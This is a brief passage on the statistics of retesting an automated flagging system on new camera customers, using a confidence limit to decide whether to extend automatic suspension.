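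The next test would also need new camera customers, because the results from the first 100 influenced the change. If the new version flagged 6 of 300 new camera customers, the upper confidence limit would be 4.3%, and the company could extend automatic suspension to camera customers.
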